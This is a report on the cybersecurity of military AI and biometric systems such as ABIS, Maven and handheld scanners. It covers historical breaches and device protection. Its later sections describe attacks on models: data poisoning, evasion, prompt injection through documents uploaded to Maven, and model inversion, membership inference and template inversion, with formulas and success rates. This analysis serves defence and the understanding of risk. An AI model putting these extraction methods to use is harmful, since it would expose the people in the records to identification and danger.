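# Cybersecurity of military AI systems and what follows when their databases are hacked

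## What military AI systems store about people

Armed forces collect data about named people: their faces, fingerprints and irises, whom they call, where they go, and whether soldiers should detain them, let them through a gate, protect them or attack them. AI software now does much of the searching, matching and ranking of these records for commanders. Cybersecurity here means preventing outsiders and disloyal insiders from reading the data, changing it or cutting off access to it. A failure harms the army that held the data and may also harm the people in the records, many of whom had little say in being included.

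Public evidence about such failures mainly concerns the databases and software platforms that feed military AI, and rarely the models themselves. Most of the known detail is American, because the United States publishes far more about its systems than Russia, China or Israel do.

### One person's record

When American soldiers stop a man at a checkpoint, his data can pass through six stages: collection, a central database, a model that matches or scores him, a list shown to a commander, a copy on a device in the field, and a log of what happened. Public sources describe these stages in separate systems, and it is not publicly known how often one person's record passes through all six.

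Military AI systems store data that soldiers collect from people they meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Biometric Collection, and More Military Doctrine* (2016) quotes a Pentagon manual on what operators collect: facial images, fingerprints, palm prints, iris images, DNA and voice samples, plus biographical details and the circumstances of the encounter. The scanner they use is an edge device, a field computer that may have to work without a network. A new model reached its first unit, a military police battalion of the North Dakota National Guard, in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *US Army begins fielding next-generation battlefield biometrics system*. The systems may also store data collected without a person's knowledge, such as an intercepted call that links their phone to someone else's or drone footage of their car outside a house.

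His scan goes to the Department of Defense Automated Biometric Identification System, or ABIS, the central American database for such scans. Biometric Update's *DOD advances biometric security while DHS faces privacy concerns* reports that it holds over 30 million biometric records, which the military shares with other federal agencies and foreign partners. The Department of the Army's *Defense Biometric Identification Records System* (2015), a legal notice that covers only US persons, states that a record may contain images of the body, name, date and place of birth, height, weight, race, Social Security number, telephone number and the place of the scan. The Army generally destroys ABIS records 75 years after the last update, or later if it still needs them.

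ABIS compares the new scan with those it already holds and sends an answer back to the soldiers. If the software finds no match, human examiners try by hand, according to the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E, *DOD Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS)*). The system is meant to help soldiers "identify, target, deny access, and/or detain" adversaries, according to the Army article *Engineers Choose Incremental Approach Over 'Big Bang'* (Bortot, 2024). Other models score people instead of identifying them. Israel's Lavender system, for example, uses calls, contacts and changes of address to estimate how likely a person is to belong to an enemy group.

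Either result can help put the man on a list of targets produced by a decision support system, which is software that gathers data and recommends actions to a human commander. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example in which the commander's staff see targets in ranked order, each with a confidence level, the sources behind it and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby.

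Soldiers at gates and checkpoints need a watchlist, a set of records of people whom a system should recognise. Mitchell (2022), in *PEO IEW&S biometrics and industry improve DOD ABIS, win Best Tech award*, describes how the Army generates the list, packages it and sends it out for users to load into their own systems. In 2021, a new tool cut the time this takes from hours or days to hours or minutes. The Department of Homeland Security holds another copy, and Defense Daily's *DoD DHS enhance interoperability respective biometric databases* describes a server that supplies every addition, edit and deletion in real time. A tablet without a network connection doesn't receive these changes, so it will still flag someone whom analysts have cleared since it last connected.

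Finally, these systems keep a log of detentions, releases, and strikes, including the damage each strike did. An enemy who obtains the log learns what the army knew and when.

It is harder to establish how closely the identity database is connected to strike planning. An Army official quoted in FEDweek's *Armed Forces News* describes a chain that runs from collection and matching to "deciding and acting", with lethal and non-lethal effects. The U.S. Army's *Biometrics Integration* argues for feeding biometric data into NGC2, the Army's new command platform, to support long-range fires, so at least part of the connection was still a plan when the Army published it.

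### Templates, thresholds and false matches

A face recognition system uses a trained model to turn each face into a biometric template, which is a list of numbers (often several hundred). The model is trained to produce more similar templates for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. To compare two faces, the system calculates a similarity score from their templates and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator.

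Biometric matching can make two kinds of error. In a false match, pictures of two different people score above the similarity threshold. In a false non-match, two pictures of the same person score below it, perhaps because of dust, age or bad light. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches.

Tiny error rates stop being tiny when the lists are long. Suppose that cameras scan 50,000 faces at a border crossing against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and that the threshold lets through one false match per million comparisons. Then:

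50,000 faces × 10,000 list entries = 500,000,000 comparisons

500,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 500 false matches

Each traveller has 10,000 chances of a false alarm at one in a million each, or a total risk of about 1%. The table shows possible results at three thresholds if 20 of the travellers really are on the list. The third column is invented for the example, since the real figure depends on the cameras and the model.

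| False match rate per comparison | False matches | Listed people found (of 20) | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 500 | 18 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50 | 16 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 million | 5 | 13 | 72% |

At the first setting, a guard who believed every alert would stop about 28 wrong people for each right one. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it assumes all strangers are equally easy to confuse. Relatives look alike, and people of the same sex, age and ancestry do to a lesser degree, so false matches will be concentrated in some families and communities. Longer lists also produce more false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, a single search through 30 million faces would turn up about 30 strangers. Ten fingerprints or a pair of irises distinguish people far better than a face does, which is one reason to collect them.

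The Department of the Army includes "misidentified persons" among the people on whom its system keeps records, so a false match can also result in a record.

### Databases, decision support and weapons

The term "military AI" covers systems that have little in common, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) criticise this usage at length in *Stop Saying "AI"*. In discussions of data about people, the systems usually confused are identity databases, decision support systems and weapons that recognise things on their own.

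Armies have used identity databases such as ABIS for years to establish who somebody is, and in 2026 the US Army is still buying new scanners to add records to its own. The AI is in the matching software, and the personal data would be just as sensitive without it.

Decision support systems rank possible actions, including whom or what to attack. They are also in wartime use. The United States has the Maven Smart System, and Israel has Lavender for people and Gospel for buildings and infrastructure. Russia and China are adopting similar systems, according to Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) in *The Data Is the Target*. King (2024) argues in *Digital Targeting* that armed forces have mostly used AI to process data for intelligence and targeting, while scholars wrote about drone swarms. US policy has a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive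 on autonomy, 3000.09, covers weapons but not decision support.

Some weapons carry recognition data on board. Wood and colleagues describe the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker trained its software on more than 800,000 frames of target images, and a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that keeps a drone on its target after the radio link fails. Such products are on the market or in service, and they carry a model of how a tank or a ship looks. Public evidence suggests that weapons that hold the face templates of named people and hunt for them on their own are still mostly prospective, as are large AI-run swarms and aircraft that plan whole missions. An enemy who recovers one of today's missiles unexploded may learn how to fool the next one, while a captured scanner with a watchlist on it may reveal names.

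A decision support system can also be an edge device, which means someone can capture it. For example, Palantir, the American data company behind Maven, sells the Army a truck called Titan that carries AI targeting software into the field and doesn't need the cloud.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an on-screen map, which combined 179 data sources in the Middle East command's 2024 version. Computer vision models search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks one, compares the available aircraft or guns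 by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) adds that the software sends each strike request up the chain of command for approval and can store the damage assessment afterwards. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions in plain English and work through documents.

According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later put the total at 13,000 in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These totals do not separate targets the software found from those it only displayed.

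Harper quotes another official who counted about 50,000 Maven users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level, according to Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. At the end of November, Adamowski (2026), *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reported a Polish contract. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the AI chief, quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. An intruder therefore has fewer systems to break into, but each gives access to more data.

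How much Maven stores about named individuals is not public. Vincent lists troop records among its inputs, presumably those of American forces, and its intelligence feeds may well include data about named enemies. Outsiders may find it harder to learn more now that the Pentagon office that took over Maven in 2026 has been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Experts have urged the office to publish as much as it did under its old name, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

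### What can happen to a target list

Security engineers protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Confidentiality means that only permitted people can read it, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and availability means that users can get it when they need it. A target list is a set of people or places proposed for attack, with the data that supports each entry. Losing each of the three properties has a quite different effect on such a list.

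If an enemy reads the list, the people on it can move, hide or throw away their phones. Leaking the supporting data may do more harm than leaking the names. An entry that cites a conversation in a particular room reveals that the room contained a microphone or an informer. If the data includes biometrics such as iris scans, the loss is also permanent because people cannot change their irises.

A loss of integrity, in which an attacker changes the data, is harder to notice. Adding an entry or altering a coordinate may cause an army to attack the wrong people, and deleting an entry may keep a general from being targeted. An attacker can also cause such errors without changing the target list. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) describes data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which uses doctored input to fool a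 model that works properly. Its example of evasion is drone imagery modified to disguise a missile launcher.

Human approval is the main check on a false entry, and speed weakens it. Probasco writes that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people made all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

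The data becomes unavailable when ransomware locks the list, jamming cuts the link or a missile hits the data centre. Commanders then go back to slower methods, which their staff may be out of practice at using. They also lose access to the "do not strike" entries, so an army that keeps firing without its data endangers hospitals as well as itself.

### Where an attacker can reach a record

Data is most exposed on the device itself. A scanner, tablet or drone may carry its own copy of some of it, and anyone who gets hold of the device can take their time trying to extract the data. Encryption helps, and so does erasing the encryption keys, which makes the data unreadable.

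An enemy within range can listen to an unencrypted radio link and can jam even an encrypted one. Ukrainian firms put recognition software on board their drones because of jamming, but this means more of the software is in hardware that may come down in enemy-held territory.

The Department of Defense's *IOT&E Report on the DOD Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) Version 1.2* describes how ABIS connects to collection devices, intelligence systems and other federal biometric databases. A weakness in one of these systems can expose data that another collected.

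The Army finished moving ABIS from its own servers to the cloud in June 2024. According to Biometric Update, the move improved security because it fits a zero trust design, in which the system checks every request for data, wherever it comes from. But the cloud also has a control plane, from which administrators configure and manage everything that runs there, so an attacker who steals an administrator's credentials may not need to attack anything else.

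Suppliers build these systems and often run them. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated. Probasco counted at least 21 companies involved in its development, and interviewees suggested there could be up to 70. Attackers could get in through any of these companies' employees, laptops or software updates.

Insiders already have access. Maven can restrict what each user sees by role and clearance, which is important with 100,000 users. But an insider who copies only data they are allowed to see is hard to distinguish from someone doing normal work.

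Finally, attackers can sometimes infer protected information about a model's training data from its behaviour, as Saltini notes. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. CSIS describes a Maven tool that works on documents uploaded by users, so such an attack is possible in principle.

The possible attackers Saltini names are Russia and China, which have committed large resources to cyber operations, poorer states such as North Korea, and non-state groups. She argues that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise than building one. This is plausible for fooling a camera that anyone can walk past, but less so for reading a list on a classified network, where the main difficulty is getting in. Some adversaries may not need to get in. Bresnick and Probasco cite a report that Iran used commercial AI models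 to find and target American bases. A fighter who finds a scanner in an abandoned vehicle has also bypassed the network's defences.

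## Early losses from handheld scanners and drones, 2001 to 2011

In Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, American troops fought people who wore no uniform and could give false names. Fingerprints and irises are harder to change, so the military began to record them. From 2004 to 2011, US forces in Afghanistan recorded the biometrics and other details of over 1.1 million people in more than 1.6 million enrolments, according to *Defense Biometrics* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. The report describes databases and scanners rather than decision-making AI, and the closest thing to AI in them was the matching software.

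Matching could connect a person to a place or a bomb. In one of GAO's examples, soldiers enrolled a man during an operation in March 2009. Two years later, the military lifted fingerprints from a piece of evidence and matched them to him. In November 2011 he enrolled again, this time voluntarily as a local hire, and the system linked him to the evidence. GAO credits the programme with identifying about 3,000 known enemy combatants, about one for every 370 people enrolled.

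Accounts differ on how many Afghans the military meant to enrol. In the U.S. Army's *Biometrics giving Afghans an identity*, an interviewee, Yelverton, gave the goal in 2010 as 1.65 million enrolments and described plans to hire Afghans to collect them at border crossings, airports and jails. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington, repeats the journalist Annie Jacobsen's statement that the Pentagon originally wanted data on 80% of the population. That would have been about 24 million people, over 20 times as many as GAO counted. The smaller goal is better supported because it comes from someone working on the programme.

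The databases included many people who were helping the Americans. Villagers volunteered, and Afghans who wanted to work on a base had to enrol. Some observers saw the danger early. Defense News' *Double-Edged Sword*, from 2009, quotes a critic who feared a slaughter in Iraq if the US military gave its databases to Iraqis, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center raised the same concern in a 2007 letter. Yet the Army's 99-page guide to biometrics in Afghanistan, published in 2011, does not mention data security on the ground, according to Biometric Update's *The latest lesson on biometric data privacy could cost people's lives*.

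### How a handheld scanner worked

The Army and Marine Corps, which made 97% of the enrolments, used a laptop kit called the Biometrics Automated Toolset and a handheld scanner called the HIIDE (Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment). The HIIDE weighed about a kilogram and had a fingerprint sensor, an iris scanner and a camera. It ran Windows XP and stored up to 22,000 profiles in a 256-megabyte database, according to New Atlas' *HIIDE portable biometric device scans iris, fingers and face*. That is about 12 kilobytes per person, so the profiles presumably held compact templates instead of ten full fingerprint images.

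Faddis and Howard (2010), in *Enhancing the Usability of the Human Machine Interface on the Handheld Interagency*, describe how soldiers used the HIIDE. A soldier scanned a person's finger or eye, and the device searched the watchlist in its memory and showed the equivalent of a red or green light. If it found no match, the soldier could enrol the person, and the device kept the new record until someone uploaded it. It also photographed faces but didn't match them, and it kept a log of matches. A HIIDE carried on patrol therefore held data on wanted people and on people the patrol had just enrolled.

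The new records could reveal a lot about a person. ALSA Center's *Biometrics* (2014), a manual for all the American services, tells soldiers to enter a person's phone number, home, occupation and family members' names as the situation allows. Soldiers also enter the reason for the enrolment, such as detention or base access. Anyone who read a record marked "base access" could infer that the person worked for the Americans or wanted to.

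Soldiers connected the HIIDE by cable to a Toolset laptop, which sent new records through a chain of servers in Afghanistan to the central database, ABIS, in West Virginia. The answer went to the unit's command by email, so soldiers did not normally get a result from ABIS on the spot. They used the same cable to load a newer watchlist, ideally every day and at least once a week. The Pentagon's full watchlist was too big for a handheld, so they loaded a subset. The list for Afghanistan alone had over 33,000 names in 2011, each with an instruction such as to detain the person, question them or keep them off bases.

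The scanner had to work offline because the network was too slow and often out of reach. ABIS took an average of 22 minutes to match a record and send its answer, but the record could take more than two weeks to arrive. The designers had specified four hours. Mountains blocked wireless signals, other military systems competed for bandwidth, and some patrols spent weeks away from any connection. In 2011 the military tested a wireless link meant to return answers within five minutes. Army officials told GAO that extending it across Afghanistan would cost about $300 million, largely for towers.

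GAO reports that about 4,000 sets of biometrics had become separated from their owners' identities, and that 1,800 were still separated in October 2011. Officials thought faulty synchronisation during data transfers was probably part of the cause. The data had lost integrity without any attack. As a result, a wanted man could pass a checkpoint even though his fingerprints were on file.

Because the scanners stored the watchlist on board, they were useful in remote valleys but also worth capturing, and the Taliban captured scanners in 2021. The best-documented losses before 2012 involved drones. People flew these aircraft and watched the video, so the drones, like the scanners, were not AI systems. But similar drones now supply footage to the computer vision models in Maven.

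### Insurgents recording Predator video

In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian-backed militants in Iraq had recorded live video from American Predator drones. US forces had found the recordings on captured laptops. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* dates the first discovery to December 2008, but De Luce's *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (2009) puts it in July 2009.

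A Predator used separate channels for control and video. The control channel was encrypted, and there is no evidence that the militants ever steered a drone. The video was left unencrypted so that troops on the ground could watch it on portable terminals, but anyone else with a suitable receiver could watch it too. Officials said the militants had used programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $25.95. Graham (2009) argues in *SkyGrabber is for porn, not for hacking Predator drones* that SkyGrabber could not intercept the video, so the officials may have named the wrong program.

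It is also unclear whether the militants picked up the signal directly from the aircraft or from a satellite that relayed it. Even a direct signal travels a long way. A Columbia University blog post, *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), considers a drone at 1,500 metres over flat ground. The distance to the horizon is roughly the square root of twice the Earth's radius times the height:

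√(2 × 6,371 km × 1.5 km) ≈ 138 km

A listener anywhere inside that circle could have a clear line of sight to the drone, and a good antenna can make up for a weak signal.

Experts disagreed about how much the video helped the militants. The security specialist Schneier, in *Intercepting Predator Video*, thought the risk was low because someone who sees random clips doesn't know where the camera is pointing. A reader, Chris Wysopal, commented under the essay that the feed also carried the drone's position. Even without that, local fighters might recognise their own village. *UAV video remains free to download* (2012) adds that a commander may want to watch a target for days to learn his habits, which fails if the target knows about the camera. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the top US military officer, said there were no reports of operational damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Such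 damage would be hard to detect, because observers would rarely know why a target had left a house early.

### Why the video was unencrypted

The Pentagon had known about the Predator's unencrypted video link since the Bosnian war of the 1990s. When engineers designed the Predator, video encryption equipment was uncommon and would have added weight and cost to a small aircraft. The military then bought many ground terminals that could only receive unencrypted video, so adding encryption later meant replacing those too. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2009) also mentions scarce bandwidth and the slight delay encryption would cause for troops watching the video. Bandwidth is the weakest of these reasons, because encryption barely increases the amount of data sent.

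The need to share the video was a better reason for leaving it unencrypted. The people who needed it included allied soldiers and Americans without security clearances, and they used many types of terminal in constantly changing locations. Schneier argues that under the National Security Agency's strict rules for encryption keys, some of them would have lost the video when they needed it most. He considers leaving it unencrypted "almost certainly the right decision", although he would have preferred simpler encryption with looser rules.

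His argument assumes that the enemy could do little with the video, and the military seems to have thought little of the insurgents' skills. De Luce reports that senior officers discussed the weakness in 2004 and 2005. They mainly worried that a country such as Russia or China might alter the video and feed it to American commanders, and they assumed that insurgents could not exploit the flaw. The Joint Staff dismissed even the concern about altered video. The Columbia post makes the fairer criticism that the original choice may have been reasonable in 1995, but interception became much easier afterwards.

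Replacing the equipment took years. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012) reports that fewer than half of Predators and Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, had encryption equipment by late 2012, and that equipping the rest would take about two more years.

### Malware at Creech air base

In September 2011, the US Air Force found malicious software on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan. Shachtman, in *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet*, reported that the software recorded the pilots' keystrokes and kept coming back after technicians removed it. Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack* repeats a report that technicians eventually had to erase the hard drives and rebuild them.

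The U.S. Air Force (2011) disputed part of this. It said the malware was a credential stealer, which collects usernames and passwords, rather than a keylogger, which records everything a person types. It also described the infected machines as stand-alone systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they supported drone operations but were separate from the flight controls. According to Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011), the Air Force called the malware a common nuisance that was not designed to send out data or video. No one has shown that any data left the base.

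The Air Force found the malware on portable hard drives that it had approved for moving information between systems. Keeping a computer off the network blocks most attackers, but crews still need to load new data, and any device that carries data in can also carry malware. The same drives could in principle carry stolen data out.

Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, wrote that the Air Force's cybersecurity unit learned of the infection from the press, two weeks late. The Air Force disputed this, saying the unit had detected the malware and told the base.

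### Iran's capture of an RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone that had been on a CIA mission over the country. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. The engineer said they then sent it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its home base in Afghanistan.

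A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, so an attacker can spoof a false position by sending counterfeit signals with altered timing. Anyone can imitate civilian GPS signals because their format is public, but the military signal is encrypted, and an attacker needs the key to copy it convincingly. The engineer's story could therefore be true only if the drone switched to the civilian signal when it lost the military one, according to UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran's GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*.

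UAS Vision's *Experts Rubbish Iran's RQ-170 GPS Hi-jacking Claim* points out that Iran would also have needed to know the stealth aircraft's position to within metres. Todd Humphreys, who studies spoofing at the University of Texas, noted that drones have antennas on top, facing away from transmitters on the ground, and that some can cancel out false signals. He also doubted the engineer's explanation for the damage to the drone's underside. A senior US official told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". Wired's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) judged spoofing possible but much harder than Iran suggested. A malfunction followed by a rough landing would explain the public evidence at least as well as a hijacking.

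Iran also claimed to have decoded all the data on board the drone. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guard said so in April 2012, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess*. As an example, he said that the drone had spied on Osama bin Laden's hideout two weeks before bin Laden's death. American newspapers had already reported stealth drone flights over the hideout, so his example is weak evidence that Iran had read any of the data. It is not publicly known whether the data was encrypted or whether the drone's keys survived the landing.

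### Encrypting the radio link

Encryption scrambles a video stream so that anyone without the key receives only noise. The difficulty is getting the key to everyone who should have it. If all the terminals share one key, an enemy who captures one terminal can watch every drone's video until the army replaces the key everywhere.

Satellite television companies had a similar problem with stolen decoders, and Nicholas Weaver, commenting on Schneier's essay, suggested copying their solution. Each terminal has its own permanent key. The drone encrypts the video with a temporary key, and the operators send out a copy of that key for each authorised terminal, encrypted with that terminal's permanent key. For 1,000 terminals and 32-byte keys, the copies total about 32 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the video. If a terminal goes missing, the operators choose a new temporary key and send no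 copy for that terminal.

Another commenter objected that coalition forces often used receivers the sender didn't know about, and that some of these couldn't register because they couldn't transmit. This is a serious obstacle in a hastily assembled coalition. But it is mainly an inventory problem, and an army that doesn't know who has its receivers can't keep its video secret by any method.

Encryption alone may not stop the altered video that officers feared in 2004. The drone also needs to attach an authentication code, a short number calculated from the video and a secret key. If someone changes the video, the receiver calculates a number that doesn't match the attached code and rejects the video.

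### Protecting a captured device

Data stored on a scanner or drone needs its own encryption, because encrypting the link protects data only in transit. Storage encryption usually uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts everything in storage, and a second key encrypts the data key. The device computes the second key from the user's PIN and a secret held in a special chip.

The chip matters because PINs are short. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values. A captor who could copy the storage to a fast computer and try 10,000 PINs a second would find the right one in under two minutes. If every attempt has to go through the chip and the chip allows only ten, the captor has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing a randomly chosen PIN.

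Designers can also keep the secret off the scanner. If a soldier carries it on a card, a scanner left in a vehicle is useless without the card, but a captor may well get both. If it is on a server, administrators can refuse to release it after a loss, but the scanner won't unlock where there is no signal. For a device like the HIIDE, at least part of the secret has to travel with the patrol.

Key erasure, which armies call zeroization, destroys the key that encrypts a device's data. Erasing a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second and makes the entire disk unreadable, whereas overwriting the disk can take hours. A soldier can erase the key by pressing a button, or the device can erase it automatically after too many wrong PINs or too many days without contact. Erasure can also be ordered by radio, but only if the device can still receive the command. Accidental erasure leaves a patrol without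 its watchlist and destroys any enrolments it hasn't uploaded.

Tamper resistance is meant to stop a captor from extracting the keys from the hardware. Manufacturers surround the chip with fine wires or sensors that detect drilling, unusual voltages or an opened case, and the chip erases its keys if they are triggered. This may defeat a militia with basic tools, but a state laboratory with several identical devices can practise on the first few. The sensors also need power, so a small battery must keep them running when the device is off.

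The Iranian engineer's account, if true, shows how automatic erasure might fail. A drone set to erase its keys in a crash might keep them if its software registers a normal landing at its home base. A safer design would also erase the keys after a long loss of contact, though drones that were merely out of range might then lose theirs.

How well encryption protects the data depends on the device's state when it is captured. If the device is off, its working memory is empty and the data key exists only in encrypted form. Unless the PIN is written on the case, the captor then has to guess it or break the chip, as the designers intended.

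Many devices keep their encryption key in memory while locked so that background programs can keep working. If a device is captured while it is on but locked, a skilled captor may be able to read the key from memory without knowing the PIN. Cutting the power doesn't erase the key at once, because memory chips hold their contents for a few seconds, or for minutes if someone chills them. Engineers can prevent this by having the device wipe the key from memory whenever it locks, but then it can't read or update its stored data until the soldier enters the PIN again.

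Encryption does not protect a device that is captured unlocked. A scanner taken from a soldier halfway through a check will decrypt records for whoever took it. The malware at Creech had a similar advantage, since software on a computer in use can often read what its user can. A short automatic lock and an erase button that works through gloves both help, but a soldier under fire may lose the device before either is used. The remaining safeguard is to store less on the device. A patrol that loads 300 names for one district can lose only those and whatever it has collected that day, while a full HIIDE could expose 22,000.

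## Recovering personal data from models and face templates, 2015 to 2026

An army can also reduce the data on a device by storing biometric templates, which are lists of numbers, instead of photographs. Researchers have turned such templates, which many engineers long considered useless to a thief, back into recognisable faces. They have also extracted personal data from trained models. They worked with civilian software and public photographs, mostly of celebrities, so their success rates are only indirect evidence about military systems.

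### Why templates seemed safe

A small colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, while a typical face template contains 512. With about 99% of the numbers gone, no one can recover the exact photograph, but an attacker needs only a picture of the same face. Engineers train the recogniser (the model that computes templates) to keep the information that distinguishes one face from another.

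Privacy rules have encouraged organisations to use templates. Shen, Gan and Xia (2026), in *LBFTI*, cite the European Union's principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what a task needs. They also cite a Chinese rule, in force since June 2025, under which organisations generally need a person's separate consent to store raw face images and should otherwise use extracted features.

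SCiFI was a face recognition system designed to keep its watchlist of faces secret even from its users. Luong, Gerbush and colleagues (2013) found that a dishonest user could send it malformed input and obtain coded versions of the listed faces without being detected. The researchers then turned the codes into sketches that people could recognise.

### Searching a model for a face

Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct the personal data behind it. The early attacks on face recognition targeted classifiers, which give a confidence score for each person they know. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, searched for the picture with the highest score for a chosen name:

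x* = the picture x that maximises p(name | x)

Here p(name | x) is the model's confidence that picture x shows the named person. The search repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise this confidence score until it stops rising. The search took as little as 1.4 seconds, or 10 to 20 minutes for more complex models. The attacker needed the name and the confidence scores, but no photograph of the person.

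Fredrikson and colleagues then asked people to use the recovered picture to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three models, they chose correctly over 80% of the time, and the most skilled participants reached nearly 95%. Accuracy was lower for the other two models but still well above chance. Rounding the confidence scores made the attack much less effective.

On deeper networks, a search over raw pixels tends to find patterns that score highly without looking like a face. In 2020, *The Secret Revealer* introduced a way round this, which was to search only among pictures from an image generator trained on public data. If G(z) is the face that the generator produces from a list of numbers z, the search becomes:

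z* = the list z that maximises p(name | G(z))

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) strengthened this kind of attack by changing the formula that guides the search and taking larger steps. They counted an attack as successful when a separate classifier identified the reconstructed face as the right person. Against a model with no defences, the success rate rose from 82% to 97% on one set of celebrity photographs and from 46% to 70% on another. Published defences performed poorly against the new attack. With one of them, NegLS, the success rate rose from 10.5% under the older attack to 69% under the new one.

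These rates depend heavily on which classifier is used to measure them. When Smith and colleagues tested the older attack's pictures with a second classifier, the rate fell from 82% to 46% for the undefended model and rose from 43% to 90% for a model trained to resist doctored images.

The second model is more worrying for an army because training a model to resist doctored images makes it rely on visible features, such as the shape of the eyes, which also help an attacker reconstruct a face. Across the defences that Smith and colleagues tested, the models that were hardest to fool generally leaked the most. An army that hardens its models against disguised targets may therefore expose more about any people in the training data. Resistance to doctored images was deliberately sacrificed in the model that leaked least, at about 6% on the first set of photographs.

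The 2026 attack requires a full copy of the model, a large set of similar data and an image generator. Someone who captures a device might well obtain the model. But the attack exposes people in the training data, who are usually not the people on the watchlist, because with most modern recognisers operators add someone to a watchlist by storing a template, without retraining the model.

### Testing whether someone was in the training data

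Membership inference answers a narrower question, which is whether a model's training data included a particular record. The attacker must already have the record, such as a photograph of a man, and be able to see the model's confidence in its answer. The simplest version compares this confidence with a threshold τ:

guess "included" if p(correct label | record) ≥ τ

This works because models tend to be more confident about examples from their own training data than about new ones.

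The attacker still has to learn which confidence scores are normal. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records went into each imitation, they can use the imitations' scores to train another model to distinguish included records from excluded ones.

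Later work simplified the attack. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that a simple threshold came "surprisingly close" to the accuracy of shadow models. The attack in *ML-Leaks* (2018) needed only one shadow model and no knowledge of the target's structure, and *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) used the threshold method for most of its tests. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) still describes comparing confidence scores as the typical approach.

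The result is only useful if membership itself is revealing. Being in a dataset of a million ordinary travellers means little, while being in a dataset of informers could be fatal. Even then, the attack produces many false alarms when few of the people tested are members. Imagine that an enemy tests 10,000 villagers, of whom 100 are in the training data, and that the attack detects 60% of members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else (both rates are invented):

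100 × 60% = 60 correct

9,900 × 10% = 990 wrong

Only about 6% of the people flagged would be in the data, but the other 94% would also be in danger if the enemy trusted the result.

### Rebuilding a face from its template

To turn templates into faces, an attacker trains a second model, called an inverter, to reverse the recogniser. The attacker runs public photographs through the recogniser and collects the templates. The inverter then learns to produce a face whose own template is close to the original, which means making this error small:

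error = ‖t − E(G(t))‖²

Here t is the template, G(t) is the picture the inverter produces and E is the recogniser. Most attacks also penalise differences between the picture and the original photograph.

Shen and colleagues credit Mai and colleagues with the first systematic study of this attack on modern face templates, in the late 2010s. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) puts that attack's success rate at 95% at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000.

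Shen and colleagues' 2026 inverter generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately and then combines them. They trained it on 70,000 photographs with a single graphics card and tested it on LFW, a standard set of 13,233 pictures. At the same threshold of one in 1,000, 99.9% of the rebuilt faces matched the photograph behind the template, and 95% matched other photographs of the same person. The second figure matters more because an attacker usually wants to find the person. That figure fell to 33% on AgeDB, a harder set where age, pose and lighting vary widely.

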